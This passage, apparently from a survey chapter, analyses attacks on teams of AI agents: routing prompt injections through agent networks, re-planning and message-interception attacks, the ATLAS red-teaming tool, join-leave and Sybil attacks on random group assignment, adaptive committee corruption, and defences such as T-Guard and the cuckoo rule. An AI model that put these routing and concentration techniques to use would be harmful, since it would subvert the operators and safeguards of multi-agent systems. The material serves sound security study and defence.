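An attacker with enough access can avoid the problem by using several routes at once. If it sends a complete copy of the request along both routes, at least one copy gets through with probability 1 − 0.60 × 0.514, or about 69%. If the link from coder to reviewer disappears, the copy sent through the planner still has a 0.40 chance of getting through, and the attacker does not need to detect the change. The drawback is that the request passes through more agents and any filters between them.

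Real links may be too narrow for this. *Agents Under Siege* (Shahroz, Tan and colleagues, 2025) considers teams in which each link carries a limited number of tokens, messages arrive late and safety filters sit between agents. The attack divides its text among the links by solving a maximum-flow, minimum-cost problem. In logistics, this standard problem involves moving as many goods as possible at the lowest shipping cost, given the capacity of each link. Here, the risk of detection takes the place of shipping cost. Because delays can change the order in which the pieces arrive, the attack also optimises the text to work in any order. It outperformed conventional attacks by up to seven times, although such a ratio can be large because the conventional attacks rarely worked.

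This design tolerates changes in timing but not the loss of a link. If the web reader's request has 200 tokens and each route can carry only 100, both halves must arrive, with a probability of 0.40 × 0.486, or about 19%. If the coder loses its link to the reviewer, half of the text never arrives. The optimisation takes the network and its capacities as given, so the attacker would have to notice the loss and solve the problem again.

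Liang and colleagues plan a single route, using a model of how influence builds up inside a team. Each agent i has a "taint" Tᵢ between 0 and 1, and the agent where the attack enters starts at 1. In every round,

Tᵢ(new) = Tᵢ + (1 − Tᵢ) × mᵢᵖ,

where mᵢ is the average taint of the agents that send messages to i, and p is a constant above 1 that weakens faint influences. Take p = 1.4, as in their main example, and an agent with two sources, one fully tainted and one clean. Its taint rises to 0.38 after one round, 0.61 after two and 0.76 after three, provided the sources stay as they are.

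The score of a route is the sum of its agents' taints, with each agent counting for less the further it is from the entry point. Detours therefore tend to raise the score, whereas an extra link can only lower a product of probabilities. If every agent were fully tainted and each step reduced an agent's weight by 10%, a route with three links would score 3.44 and one with six links 5.22.

The longer routes worked better in the experiments. In a mesh, where many agents are connected to one another, the model chose a route with six links although one with three was available. With Magentic-One running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempts to divert the team into harmless but irrelevant actions succeeded 62% of the time along the planned route and 32% along the route with the fewest links. Liang and colleagues attribute this to repetition, since influence accumulates as agents exchange messages over many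 rounds. If they are right, the probabilities in the worked graph aren't fixed, because an agent becomes easier to persuade after hearing the request from several other agents. In trees, chains and rings, where there was often only one possible route, the choice of method changed the success rate by at most 4 percentage points.

Liang and colleagues also tried sending the instruction everywhere without knowing the topology. In a chain built on Magentic-One with GPT-4o, this lowered the attack's success rate from 50% to 16% for harmless diversions and from 42% to 4% for harmful commands. The calculation above, in which copies on two routes raised the chance to 69%, assumed that every copy was as persuasive as a single well-aimed one, but an instruction that isn't written for a particular agent is probably less persuasive. Knowing the topology may help the attacker more by showing which agent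 each version has to convince than by showing where to send the request.

Across all three systems, five topologies and three models, the full attack succeeded in 40% to 78% of attempts, with 50 runs for each combination of settings. Stars and trees were generally the easiest to attack because their central agents relay messages to many others. Chains were among the harder topologies to compromise, even though the last agent's output in a chain of seven still closely resembled the original instruction, with an average similarity of 0.90. Evidently, an agent can receive an instruction nearly intact and still not act on it.

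All of these runs used a fixed topology. Liang and colleagues write that the attacker can keep recalculating the route as the connections change, but they did not test this. Their design would make recalculating difficult because the attacking text contains a nested instruction for each agent along the route, which fixes the route before the web reader opens the page. If the coder then loses its link to the reviewer, a request that has already reached the coder is stuck there. In the first version of the paper, the attacker could not read messages between agents, so it would have had no direct way to learn what had happened.

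The attack did adapt its wording. Liang and colleagues tested it on two widely used applications, a financial trading team of twelve agents and a research assistant with eight. They allowed up to ten rewrites per scenario, and the attack succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios, after four rounds on average. In one trading scenario, the system stored a corrupted report in memory and used it later when analysing a different company. A map of a single run would not show this route between the two jobs. Two of the three failures occurred because the altered text ended up in a file that no agent read again. In the third, the system passed on mostly numbers, which left little room for an instruction.

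### Choosing again during an attack

*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that comes closer to re-planning. It controls some of the team's links instead of an agent, and can read and alter the messages sent over them. In every round, an attacking model uses the intercepted messages, the graph of the team and its own previous moves to choose a recipient and an intermediate goal, or to leave the messages alone. A further step rewrites the chosen message while keeping it close to the original in meaning and wording.

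The attacking model learned this in a simulated team. A tree search tried different sequences of moves, another model rated the results, and training made the better-rated moves more likely. On a benchmark of complex team tasks, the attack's success rate rose from 31.9% without training to 90.2% with it. Across six sets of tasks and three team arrangements (flat, chain and hierarchical), it ranged from 71.8% to 95.3%.

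Yan and colleagues let the attacking model choose its goal after seeing the task, and count an attack as successful if that goal appears in the team's final output. They attribute part of the attack's strong results on complex tasks to this freedom. An attacker seeking one particular harm, such as the release of customer records, might succeed less often, because it could not switch to an easier goal.

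The arrangement differed between experiments but stayed the same within each one. The flat and chain teams had only three agents by default, so they offered few routes. Since the attacking model receives the graph as input every round, the researchers could give it an updated graph after each change. It is unknown whether the model would then make good choices, because it was never trained on a team whose links changed partway through.

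*ATLAS* responds to failure more explicitly. Dreadnode, which offers the attack as a testing product, explains the design in its documentation, *Multi-Agent Red Teaming*. ATLAS first probes six aspects of the team's defences, including whether tools check who is asking and whether agents accept delegated requests more readily than direct ones. It then chooses among eight modes of attack, each combining a way of framing the request, a point of entry and a number of turns. It gives more weight to modes that lead to real tool use and less to those that produce only refusals.

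To choose a mode, ATLAS uses Bellman's rule, which works backwards from a goal and values each position by the best position it can lead to. In the worked graph, the same rule gives the specialist a value of 1. Every other agent takes the value of its best link, which is the link's probability times the value of the agent it leads to. The reviewer's value is then 0.9, the coder's 0.81 and the planner's 0.5. The web reader's value is 0.486, the larger of 0.6 × 0.81 through the coder and 0.8 × 0.5 through the planner. When the link from coder to reviewer disappears, the coder's value falls to zero and the web reader's to 0.40.

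ATLAS reached 85.9% success across 25 objectives, four business settings and four models, and needed 5.7 queries per objective. GOAT, the best competing attack, reached 82.5% with 10.7 queries. ATLAS's main advantage is therefore speed, which matters if the operator blocks suspicious accounts or changes the team often. The study counted an attack as successful only if an agent used the tool in question.

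If an agent agrees to a request but no tool runs, ATLAS tries again through a different delegation path. This only loosely resembles the switch from the coder's route to the planner's. The environments that Dreadnode supplies for these business settings are pipelines of three agents with increasing privileges, which leave little choice of route. The retry places the request in a message between two agents instead of sending it to the first agent. A tester can insert text there directly, but a real attacker would need some way to influence that message. The retry also responds to an agent's failure to act rather than to a lost link.

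| Study | What the attacker chooses | When it can choose again | Connections during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahroz and colleagues | How to divide the text among the links | The plan precedes the attack | Fixed |
| Liang and colleagues | The route and the wording | Between attempts, for the wording | Fixed, with five topologies compared |
| Yan and colleagues | The recipient, the intermediate goal and the altered message | In every round | Fixed, with three arrangements compared |
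| *ATLAS* | The framing, the point of entry and the number of turns | After each attempt | Fixed in the supplied three-agent pipelines |

So the four studies are good evidence that attackers can cope with many different teams, and that some can respond to what agents say and do. But none measures what happens when a team's connections change during an attack. The difference between zero and 0.40 in the worked example was calculated rather than measured, and these attacks might succeed less often against a changing team than they did in the studies.

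### Closing every route at once

T-Guard, the defence that Liang and colleagues propose, tries to contain an attack along whichever route it takes. It starts with the agents that read outside material. For a web page, it compares the agent's summary with one made from a screenshot. If the two differ too much, it uses the model of how taint spreads to work out which other agents may be affected, and restricts them from actions such as changing important files or contacting other agents. It calculates trust from the team's graph, unlike detectors that learn what normal message graphs look like.

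T-Guard cut the average success rate of attacks from 48.4% to 5.2%, a large effect that means it stopped about 89% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Its average block rate of 94.8% is higher because it includes attacks that would have failed anyway, and more than half of the attacks failed without T-Guard. T-Guard delayed requests by about 31 milliseconds under normal load.

It is unclear how much of T-Guard's protection comes from using the topology. The part that uses the graph acts only after the page check raises an alert, and that check alone caught about 94% of injections. An attacker who knew about the check would try to write text that passes it, as attackers did with the filters among the twelve defences for language models. Liang and colleagues tested T-Guard on one system with one model, in five fixed topologies, but it could in principle follow a changing team if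 the operator supplied an up-to-date graph.

A check at the tool itself applies whichever route an attack takes through the team. Dreadnode's *Attacking Multi-Agent Systems* describes a treasury agent that refuses a stranger's request for a transfer but obeys when another agent on its team forwards the same request. Dreadnode recommends requiring human approval for such actions whichever agent asks, authenticating messages, and recording where each instruction came from. Authentication stops impostors but not a genuine team member that has been fooled. Records of origin help only if they are kept in each summary, and Wang and Mannby's weaker sub-agent passed on the warning about a forged file in barely half of its reports.

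Models that resist manipulation make an attack less likely to succeed along any route. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 99.3% of attacks in *ATLAS*, though that still leaves room for an attacker who can keep trying. GPT-4.1 gave way in 62.9% and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in 38.6%, so a more capable model is not always safer. An operator cannot rely on the supplier's name either, because an older Claude model, 3.7 Sonnet, was the easiest of the three to attack in the experiments by Liang and colleagues.

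Making every link more resistant helps most on long routes, because the reductions multiply. If the software company halved the probability on every link, the success rate of the planner's route would fall from 0.40 to 0.10 and that of the longer route from 0.486 to 0.061. An attacker who chose well would then go through the planner, so cutting the link from coder to reviewer would make no difference. But one careless new agent could undo most of the improvement. Suppose the planner adds an assistant that accepts 90% of what the web reader sends, and the specialist acts on 45% of what the assistant forwards. The new route would succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, about the same as the planner's route before the company halved the probabilities.

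## Leaving and rejoining to gather attackers in one group

An attacker can change a team's membership instead of its connections. Suppose the software company replaces its own reviewers with an open pool of 1,000 agents supplied by many firms. It assigns the agents at random to 50 groups of about 20, and each group votes on which programs to release. An attacker has enrolled 50 agents, or 5% of the pool. On average, each group has one malicious agent and 19 honest ones, and fewer than one random assignment in 10,000 would give the attacker a majority in any group.

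The attacker now picks one group as its target. Each of its agents outside that group leaves the pool and rejoins as a newcomer, getting a new random group each time, until it reaches the target, where it stays. Each try has a 1 in 50 chance of success, so an agent needs 50 tries on average. About 49 agents start outside the target, so gathering them all takes about 49 × 50 = 2,450 rejoins. The target then contains 50 malicious agents and about 19 honest ones, which gives the attacker 72% of the votes. A bare majority of 20 to 19 takes only about 19 × 50 = 950 rejoins.

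Researchers call this a join-leave attack. Each group assignment is random, and the bias comes only from the attacker choosing which assignments to keep. A static attacker, which doesn't react to the assignments, would gain nothing by rejoining because each agent's latest assignment would be as random as its first.

The attack needs few agents. Haeupler and Paramonov (2026), in *Maintaining Random Assignments under Adversarial Dynamics*, point out that with g groups, a malicious share of about 1/g is enough. Here that is 20 agents, or 2% of the pool. The attack also needs few rejoins, since gaining a bare majority takes about one rejoin per agent in the pool. Aradhya, Gilbert and Hobor (2022), in *OverChain*, likewise note that the number of rejoins grows only linearly.

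### The cuckoo rule

The company cannot tell malicious newcomers from honest ones. In an open pool, it may not even be able to tell a newcomer from an agent that left a minute ago. It could reassign everyone after each arrival so that attackers couldn't keep a favourable group assignment, but that would mean moving 1,000 agents every time.

*Towards a scalable and robust DHT* (Awerbuch and Scheideler, 2009) solved the problem by moving only a few members. A DHT, or distributed hash table, spreads stored data over many computers. The paper's method, the cuckoo rule, is named after the bird that pushes others out of the nest. It gives every member a point on a line from 0 to 1, and the members on one stretch of the line form a group. Their earlier paper, *Robust Random Number Generation for Peer-to-Peer Systems* (2006), sets out the rule.

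1. A newcomer gets a random point x.
2. The system finds the small region that contains x. Its length is about k/n, where n is the number of honest members, so it holds about k honest members on average.
3. Everyone already in that region moves to a new random point.
4. These moves do not displace anyone else.

Haeupler and Paramonov analyse a simpler version, in which the newcomer gets a random group and k random members of that group each move to a new random group. It shows well why the rule works. Let p be the malicious share of the whole pool and p′ the malicious share of the target group. When a malicious agent joins the target, the group gains one malicious member and loses k random ones, of whom p′k are malicious on average. The target also receives members displaced from other groups, about k for every newcomer it admits, and about pk of these are malicious. For each newcomer, the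 number of malicious members in the target therefore changes by about

1 − p′k + pk,

which is negative once p′ exceeds p + 1/k. Beyond that point, each further success costs the attacker more members than it brings.

With 5% malicious agents, the attacker's share of the target group tends to fall once it reaches 38% if k = 3, or 15% if k = 10. An honest majority is safe on average if p + 1/k is less than one half, and in a large group, chance fluctuations are very unlikely to raise the attacker's share to half. A group of 20 has less protection, because 38% of it is almost eight members, only two or three short of half.

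The number of members to move depends on the malicious share, p, but not on the size of the pool. Awerbuch and Scheideler write ε for the number of malicious members per honest one and require ε < 1 − 1/k. A region contains about k honest members and εk malicious ones, so the average number moved per arrival must be more than 1/(1 − 2p).

| Malicious share p | Malicious members per honest one (ε) | k must exceed | Average number moved per arrival must exceed |
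|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 1.06 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 3 | 5 |
| 45% | 0.82 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 49% | 0.96 | 25.5 | 50 |

Under this condition, every group of at least a constant times log n members keeps an honest majority, with high probability, over a number of rejoins polynomial in n. The appendix of Haeupler and Paramonov contains a proof sketch with more conservative constants. The sketch requires k ≥ 3 and p ≤ 0.5 − 1.1/k, and it assumes p ≤ 1/6 so that group sizes stay close to the average. The company's pool meets these conditions with k = 3. For malicious shares between one sixth and one half, the guarantee depends on the original proof.

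### What the guarantee assumes

If the group's members draw the random numbers together, a malicious member can abort a draw after seeing the result and repeat this until it likes the outcome. Awerbuch and Scheideler limit this with a protocol in which the m members of a group take turns leading a draw, and a member whose draw fails can accuse one other member of spoiling it. If t members are malicious and t < m/6, at least m − 2t of the m draws succeed. In the worst case, the condition on the malicious share then tightens from ε < 1 − 1/k to ε < (m − 2t)/m − 1/k. For a group of 20 with three malicious members, the condition becomes ε < 0.7 − 1/k. If the company runs the pool, it can avoid the problem by drawing the numbers itself.

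Gambs, Guerraoui and colleagues (2011) note in *Scalable and Secure Aggregation in Distributed Networks* that the guarantee also fails if the attacker can force honest members out, for example by overloading them. A different protocol covers that case, but the malicious share must stay below one fifth instead of one half. An attacker might overload an AI agent by sending it long documents until it exhausts its budget.

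Malicious members can also gain by never leaving. *Analytical Study of Adversarial Strategies in Cluster-based Overlays* (Anceaume, Ludinard and colleagues, 2009) studied groups in which a small core makes the decisions and spare members replace those who leave. Malicious members stay whenever they can while honest ones come and go, so the number of malicious members in a group never falls. The attacker wins when it holds more than a third of the core, which the paper found can happen very quickly.

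Anceaume and colleagues counter this by making every identity expire after a fixed time, so that all members have to rejoin. The share of groups the attacker controls then settles at a bounded level, however many it controlled at the start. This works only if the attacker's members leave when their identities expire, so the scheme relies on a trusted authority to issue dated certificates that any member can check.

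### From theorem to working system

The constant in "a constant times log n" can be large. In *Commensal Cuckoo*, Sen and Freedman (2012) simulated the cuckoo rule with up to 8,192 members. They counted a group as failed when more than a third of its members were faulty, the usual limit for agreement protocols. Before each rejoin, the simulated attacker withdrew a faulty member from the group with the smallest faulty share. This kept its faulty members in the groups closest to failing, and worked better than targeting one group throughout.

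With groups of 64, the largest pool (8,192 members) survived 100,000 rejoins only when about 0.2% of its members, or roughly 16, were faulty. *Tiny Groups Tackle Byzantine Adversaries* (Jaiyeola, Patron and colleagues, 2017) reports this figure as the share at which every group keeps a non-faulty majority, but the simulation applied the stricter one-third test. Under that test, the theorem requires ε < 1/2 − 1/k, which for k = 4 allows 20% of members to be faulty. The simulated system tolerated about a hundredth of the share the theorem seems to allow.

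Sixteen faulty members would not make up a third of a 64-member group even if they all joined it. With so few faulty members, a group can fail only if it has become much smaller than average. Sen and Freedman attributed the problem to bad luck in the individual moves. In a run with k = 4, a single arrival displaced anywhere from 0 to 18 members. The group that eventually failed had sometimes admitted two newcomers in a row without receiving any displaced members in between.

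Sen and Freedman changed the rule in two ways. A group that admits a newcomer now moves a fixed number of random members, k, scaled to the group's current size. It also turns newcomers away until at least k − 1 displaced members have arrived since the last newcomer it admitted. With these changes, and with k as high as 12, groups of 64 tolerated more than 32 times as many faulty members as before. Jaiyeola and colleagues put that number at about 7% of the largest pool. Turning newcomers away creates a new weakness, because if malicious members leave the system whenever the rule tells them to move, groups may wait for arrivals that never come and stop admitting anyone. To address this, Sen and Freedman have the group that sends a member away notify the group that should receive it.

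The software company's 5% would fall within this improved limit, but its groups of 20 are much smaller than 64. Every member exchanges messages with every other, so going from 20 to 64 would multiply the number of messages by about ten. In one experiment that Jaiyeola and colleagues cite, groups of 30 already caused significant delays. They instead use far smaller groups, with about log log n members, and accept that a small fraction of these will have a malicious majority. That may be fine for collecting statistics, but an attacker who wants to release a harmful program needs only one such group.

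### What an honest majority does not prevent

The cuckoo rule protects majorities but little else. A single malicious agent can still get into any group it chooses by rejoining until it lands there. Haeupler and Paramonov add that a chosen set of members can meet in a chosen group at a chosen time, provided the set is smaller than 1/k of an average group. With groups of 20 and k = 3, that allows up to six members. The proof in their appendix covers only sets up to half that size, n/(2kg), or three members here.

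The appendix gives the time needed as 12n/g steps, or 240 in the example. But the proof counts only the times a chosen member lands in the target group, and each of these can take up to g rejoins on average. The bound is therefore better read as about 12n rejoins, or 12,000 in the example, which agrees with the "linear" time in the lemma. In practice the agents should meet much sooner. Each time a chosen agent lands in the group, any that arrived earlier has a 15% chance of being among the three members who must leave. Allowing for this, bringing three agents together takes about 180 rejoins, compared with 150 without the rule.

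Three agents cannot outvote the other 17, but they may be able to do harm without winning a vote. As in Spera's example, one agent with access to customer records and another that can send data outside could together leak the records, even if the rest of the group was honest. An operator who relies on random assignment to keep certain agents apart therefore needs a stronger guarantee than the cuckoo rule offers.

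### Redrawing on a schedule

Proactive resampling comes closer to true randomness. Whenever a member gets a random group at time t, it automatically draws a new one at times t + 2, t + 4, t + 8 and so on. An agent that joins at step 100 would redraw at steps 102, 104, 108 and 116. This adds only nine moves per arrival over the next 1,000 steps.

The redraws make a lucky placement temporary, so an attacker that wants an agent in the target group at step 1,000 gains nothing from an early success. Since the gaps between redraws keep doubling, only about log₂ 1,000, or ten, of the agent's draws could still count at the end. With 50 groups, ten tries give the attacker about an 18% chance of success, whereas under the cuckoo rule it could keep trying until it succeeded. In general, the probability that a given member is in a given group at a given time is at most O(log n)/g, where O(log n) means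 some constant times log n.

This protects against an attacker who draws many times for the same member. Haeupler and Paramonov found another attack, temporal selection, that needs only one draw for each member or task because it changes the available options first. Suppose an orchestrator gives three tasks, one after another, to agents that it picks at random from four, one of whom is malicious. If the four agents stay the same, the chance that the malicious one gets at least one task is

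1 − (3/4)³ = 37/64, or 58%.

Now suppose that the attacker can knock out an honest agent after each failure. The malicious agent's chance rises from 1/4 to 1/3 and then to 1/2, so its overall chance is

1 − (3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2) = 3/4.

Haeupler and Paramonov's own illustration has the same numbers but concerns random walks on a small graph, from which the attacker deletes edges.

The attack disproves a claim published by Bhattacharya, Saranurak and Sukprasert in 2022. They studied jobs that choose at random among the machines still running while an attacker removes machines. They claimed that under proactive resampling, the number of jobs on a machine would, with high probability, be at most O(log n) · L + O(log n), where n is the total number of jobs and L is the average number that a completely fresh assignment would put on that machine.

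Haeupler and Paramonov's Theorem 1 gives a counterexample. It describes a system of n jobs in which an attacker uses O(n³) removals to bring an average of Ω(√n) jobs (at least a constant times √n) to a machine S. A fresh assignment at any moment would put only O(1) jobs there (no more than a fixed number, however large n is).

1. Each job starts with 10,000 options, one of which includes S. The attacker divides the jobs into 100 batches of 100.
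2. It waits until the scheduled redraws are so far apart that no job will draw twice during the rest of the attack.
3. Just before the first batch redraws, it removes machines until each job in the batch has 100 options left, one of which includes S. On average, one of the 100 jobs then lands on S.
4. It takes the option of S away from the jobs that missed, so that a fresh assignment could not send them there.
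5. It does the same with each of the other batches.

At the end, about 100 jobs use S, although a fresh assignment at any point would have put fewer than two there on average. At this size, 100 could still be within a large constant multiple of log n, but √n eventually exceeds any constant multiple of log n.

The counterexample is not a practical attack at this scale, since it would take 10,000³, or a trillion, removals. Haeupler and Paramonov also have a version for random walks that takes a number of steps proportional to n. It overloads a link by a factor of order n^ε, where ε is 1/101 in the appendix. For a million nodes, n^(1/101) is about 1.15. The proof is not optimised for the largest possible ε, so a real attack might do better.

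### Keeping placements from the same few moments

Temporal selection works by combining placements from many moments that each suited the attacker. The remedy, which Haeupler and Paramonov call temporal aggregation, is to ensure that all current placements come from only a few moments. If a fresh assignment at any one moment would put at most L malicious agents in the target group, and the current placements come from m moments, then the group can hold at most mL malicious agents, because the attacker can keep at most L from each moment.

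Their simplest method, greedy temporal aggregation, treats all members who were last placed at the same step as one batch. Whenever two batches are within a factor of two in size, it redraws both together, which merges them. The remaining batches must all differ in size by more than a factor of two, as in 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, so a pool of 1,000 members can contain at most eight batches.

Theorem 2 assumes that the system runs for T steps and that, at each step, a fresh assignment would have a load of at most L with probability at least 1 − δ. The load can be the number of malicious agents in a group or the number of jobs on a machine. Under the greedy method, the actual load at time T is then at most L · O(log n), with probability at least 1 − δT. If the attacker causes q draws, the method adds at most q · O(log n) more draws. In the proof, this bound is log₁.₅ n + 4 for each of the attacker's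 draws, or about 21 extra moves per rejoin in a pool of 1,000.

Landmark resampling keeps the doubling schedule of proactive resampling but shifts each redraw to a nearby round number in binary, so that different members redraw together. For example, members placed at steps 5, 6 and 7 all redraw at steps 16 and 32. Theorem 3 bounds the load at L · O(log T), with probability at least 1 − δ · O(log T), and the number of extra draws at q · O(log T). The chance of failure now grows with the logarithm of the running time instead of the running time, which matters in a system that runs for months.

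Neither theorem guarantees the company an honest majority. When 50 malicious agents fall at random into 50 groups, the fullest group rarely holds more than five. Eight batches of five would put 40 malicious agents in one group, more than twice the 19 honest agents in a typical group. An attacker might never get near this limit, but the theorem does not rule it out. The cuckoo rule gives a firm guarantee about majorities, while temporal aggregation gives a looser one about many kinds of concentration. An operator who needed both guarantees would have to combine the two methods, and Haeupler and Paramonov do not analyse that combination.

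The 2022 paper's main result, about sparse networks that approximately preserve distances, still holds despite the error. Haeupler and Paramonov prove it with the greedy method, and Fine, Kaplan and Stemmer had already published another proof.

### Would this work for AI agents?

These theorems and simulations concern computers in peer-to-peer networks. The mathematics would apply equally to a pool of AI agents under the same assumptions, but a limit on the malicious share may be hard to enforce because anyone who can run one agent can run many copies under different names. With 950 honest agents in the pool, an attacker with 950 false identities would have a majority in about half the groups without rejoining at all. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. The cuckoo rule cannot defend against it, because the number of members to move, 1/(1 − 2p), grows without limit as the malicious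 share p approaches one half. Aradhya and colleagues note that most earlier defences against rejoining rely on something else to limit false identities.

Proof-of-work is one way to limit them. Newcomers must solve a computing puzzle, so an attacker's share of the identities stays close to its share of the computing power. Jaiyeola and colleagues also make identities expire, to stop an attacker from saving them up for one large attack. For AI agents, the puzzle might have to take a lot of computing. An honest reviewer runs a language model on every program, but a malicious one can send its votes with a short script, and the attacker could use the computing power it saves to solve more puzzles.

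Verified ownership may suit a commercial pool better. If the company knows which firm owns each agent, it can limit the number of agents per firm. It can also recognise a returning agent and put it back in its old group, so rejoining gains the attacker nothing. The attacker would then need a new identity for every draw, or 2,450 identities in the example, though each new identity would also be free of any earlier bad record. The company must not assign groups using a formula that the attacker can compute from an identity in advance. Otherwise, as Aradhya and colleagues explain, an attacker could test identities privately and enrol only those that lead to the right group.

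Even a small charge for each entry would cost the attacker more, since an honest agent pays it once and a malicious one about 50 times. Watching for unusual numbers of arrivals may work less well because agents often exist for only minutes, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues observed. If the company's pool replaced each honest agent once an hour, 22,800 honest agents would arrive each day, and 2,450 rejoins spread over that day would raise the total by only 11%.

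Moving an agent may also waste more work than moving a computer in a storage network. An agent partway through a job has read files, exchanged messages and built up context that the next group cannot use. With k = 3, the 2,450 rejoins would trigger 7,350 further moves, and the average honest agent would move about seven times. If each needed five minutes to catch up after a move, the pool would lose about 600 hours of agent time. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the company could rejoin just to cause these delays. Letting agents take their context with them would save time, but a malicious agent could then carry one group's secrets into the next.

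These drawbacks depend on the work. A reviewer that reads each program from scratch has no context to lose, so the company could draw a new random group for every program. Agents would then gain nothing by leaving and rejoining, provided the draw took place after the program arrived and nobody could predict it. The company would not need the cuckoo rule or its successors, although a very small group might still lack an honest majority by chance. Long projects are harder to protect because their agents need to stay together, which gives an attacker time to gather its own agents in the group.

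Reshuffling also offers little protection against an attacker who corrupts honest agents after they join. The cuckoo rule relies on the share of malicious agents staying within its limit, but an agent that reads web pages can be honest when it joins and be compromised by a poisoned page an hour later. If the rule then moves that agent to another group with its context intact, the planted instruction moves with it.

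## Corrupting different members as roles become known

An attacker can also change which agents it compromises without changing the group's membership. Suppose the software company has a pool of 100 agents, of which the attacker can compromise at most ten. For each program, the company randomly draws a committee of seven agents, which decides by majority vote whether to release the program.

A static attacker has to choose its ten agents before the draw and wins if at least four of them land on the committee. There are about 16 billion possible committees, and the attacker has a majority in

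C(10,4) × C(90,3) + C(10,5) × C(90,2) + C(10,6) × 90 + C(10,7) = 25,699,080

of them, or 0.16%. An adaptive attacker waits until the company announces the committee, then compromises four of its seven members. It wins every time and has six corruptions to spare.

If the budget of ten covers the whole run, the adaptive attacker can capture only two committees. If the budget applies to each moment, the attacker can release the first four agents and capture every later committee. A larger committee helps only if its majority exceeds the budget. A committee of 21 needs 11 votes, one more than the attacker can control, but the company would pay for three times as many reviews.

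The attacker is certain to win only if it can compromise four agents between the announcement and the vote. Theorists usually assume that corruption is instant, but compromising a language-model agent may take several attempts. Even if the attacker tries each of the seven members only once and each attempt works half the time, it still gets a majority in 50% of cases, about 300 times as often as the static attacker.

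### Hiding the committee, then replacing it

The obvious defence is to keep the committee's membership secret until it has voted. Algorand, a payment system that Gilad, Micali and colleagues described in 2017, does this with private lotteries. Each participant combines its secret key with a public random number to get a result that nobody else can predict, and is on the committee if that result falls below a threshold. Members publish their votes with a proof of selection that anyone can check, so the attacker learns who they are only once they have voted.

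Voting reveals a committee member, so an attacker could compromise it before it sends another message. Algorand therefore draws a new committee for each step of the protocol, and each member sends only one message per step. The member deletes its signing key before sending the message, so that an attacker who compromises the member afterwards can't use the same key to sign the opposite vote.

When the committee is hidden, the adaptive attacker must again guess which agents to corrupt. But private lotteries make the committee's size vary, which helps the attacker slightly. If each of the 100 agents has a 7% chance of selection, compromised members outnumber honest ones about 0.35% of the time, roughly twice the figure for a committee of exactly seven. Algorand's committees have thousands of members, so compromised majorities are far rarer there.

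The company's reviewers could work this way, because each one reads a program and returns a single verdict, but the database specialist could not, because its colleagues have to know where to send their requests. Replacing a coder after each message would also waste time, because each new coder might have to spend an hour reading the same files. If an orchestrator makes the draw, an attacker who can read the orchestrator's messages learns the result at once.

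### Attackers that move from host to host

Ostrovsky and Yung's *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (1991) introduced the mobile attacker, which spreads from computer to computer while the operators clean the ones it has already infected. Suppose an attacker needs three hours to compromise an agent, and the company restores every agent from a clean copy once every 24 hours. The attacker can then control at most eight agents at once, but it could compromise 56 in a week.

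Those 56 visits matter if what the attacker collects stays useful. Suppose the company splits a password into five parts held by five agents, and any three parts can rebuild it. An attacker that controls only one agent at a time can still collect three parts in nine hours. Cryptographers deal with this by renewing all the parts at regular intervals, so that old parts can't be combined with new ones. The attacker then has to collect three parts within one interval.

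Restoring a language-model agent has to include restoring its memory. Otherwise the fresh copy could read planted material, such as the corrupted report in Liang and colleagues' trading scenario.

### Striking the agents that help

Agents can reveal their roles through their actions, such as helping a teammate. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that strikes one agent and then those most likely to help it. They tested it on teams of combat units in the video game StarCraft II. The units had learned to cooperate by reinforcement learning and shared a value function, which estimates how well the team will do if its members take a given set of actions.

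The attack has four steps.

1. A model trained on earlier battles predicts the next few moments. The attacker favours a starting time at which the whole attack would lower the team's estimated prospects the most.
2. It picks one agent at random and replaces that agent's action with the one the value function rates worst for the team.
3. It calculates how the other agents' preferences among their actions would shift in response, and selects those with the largest shifts.
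4. For the next three time steps, it replaces the actions of these helpers in the same way.

The attacker uses the team's own value function to predict which agents will help, instead of waiting to see which ones do, so it needs a great deal of inside knowledge. The table gives the average share of battles won over six scenarios. The middle column shows attackers from earlier work that target one agent at a time.

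| How the team was trained | No attack | Single-target attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.7% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Against single-target attackers | 97.0% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Against Wolfpack | 99.4% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

The results behind these averages varied widely by scenario. In two scenarios, the ordinary team won only 10% and 11% of its battles under Wolfpack's attack. In another, the single-target attackers did more damage than Wolfpack, with the team winning 72% of its battles under their attacks and 84% under Wolfpack's.

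Part of Wolfpack's advantage may come from attacking more agents. Its budget is measured in time steps, so an attack on a first victim and three helpers changes ten actions in four steps, while a single-target attack of the same length changes four. The choice of helpers also matters. In the two scenarios that Lee and colleagues examined more closely, the attack was weaker when it chose the helpers and the timing at random, and also when it chose the agents nearest to the first victim.

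A team that had trained against single-target attackers lost 41% of its battles to Wolfpack. It had learned to rescue one agent in trouble, and Wolfpack exploits that response. In a replay of one battle, a team that had trained against Wolfpack did better because agents outside the attacked group covered for the helpers. No one has tested whether teams of language models have the same weakness. If the software team's planner sends every disputed program to the same second reviewer, an attacker could similarly provoke a dispute and then concentrate on that reviewer.

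### Why a defence needs memory

An operator who cannot see which agents are compromised has to judge them by their behaviour and decide how far back to look. The most detailed research on this choice comes from distributed training, in which a server trains a model with the help of many computers, called workers. In every round, each worker uses a random sample of data to compute a gradient, a list of numbers the server uses to adjust the model. Honest workers send different gradients because their samples differ. The server combines the gradients, often by taking a median so that a few extreme values have little effect, and adjusts the model slightly.

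An attacker can hide within the normal variation among honest workers' gradients. Suppose five of 25 workers are compromised and each gradient is a single number. Honest values scatter around the true value with standard deviation σ, and the five compromised workers all send a value one σ below it. That value doesn't look odd, since 16% of honest values are lower still. But the median of all 25 is now roughly the eighth-lowest of the 20 honest values, about 0.3σ below the true value. This error has the same direction in every round, so it adds up while the honest noise cancels out. In general, if a share δ of the workers is compromised, *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) puts the hidden bias on the order of σ√δ per round.

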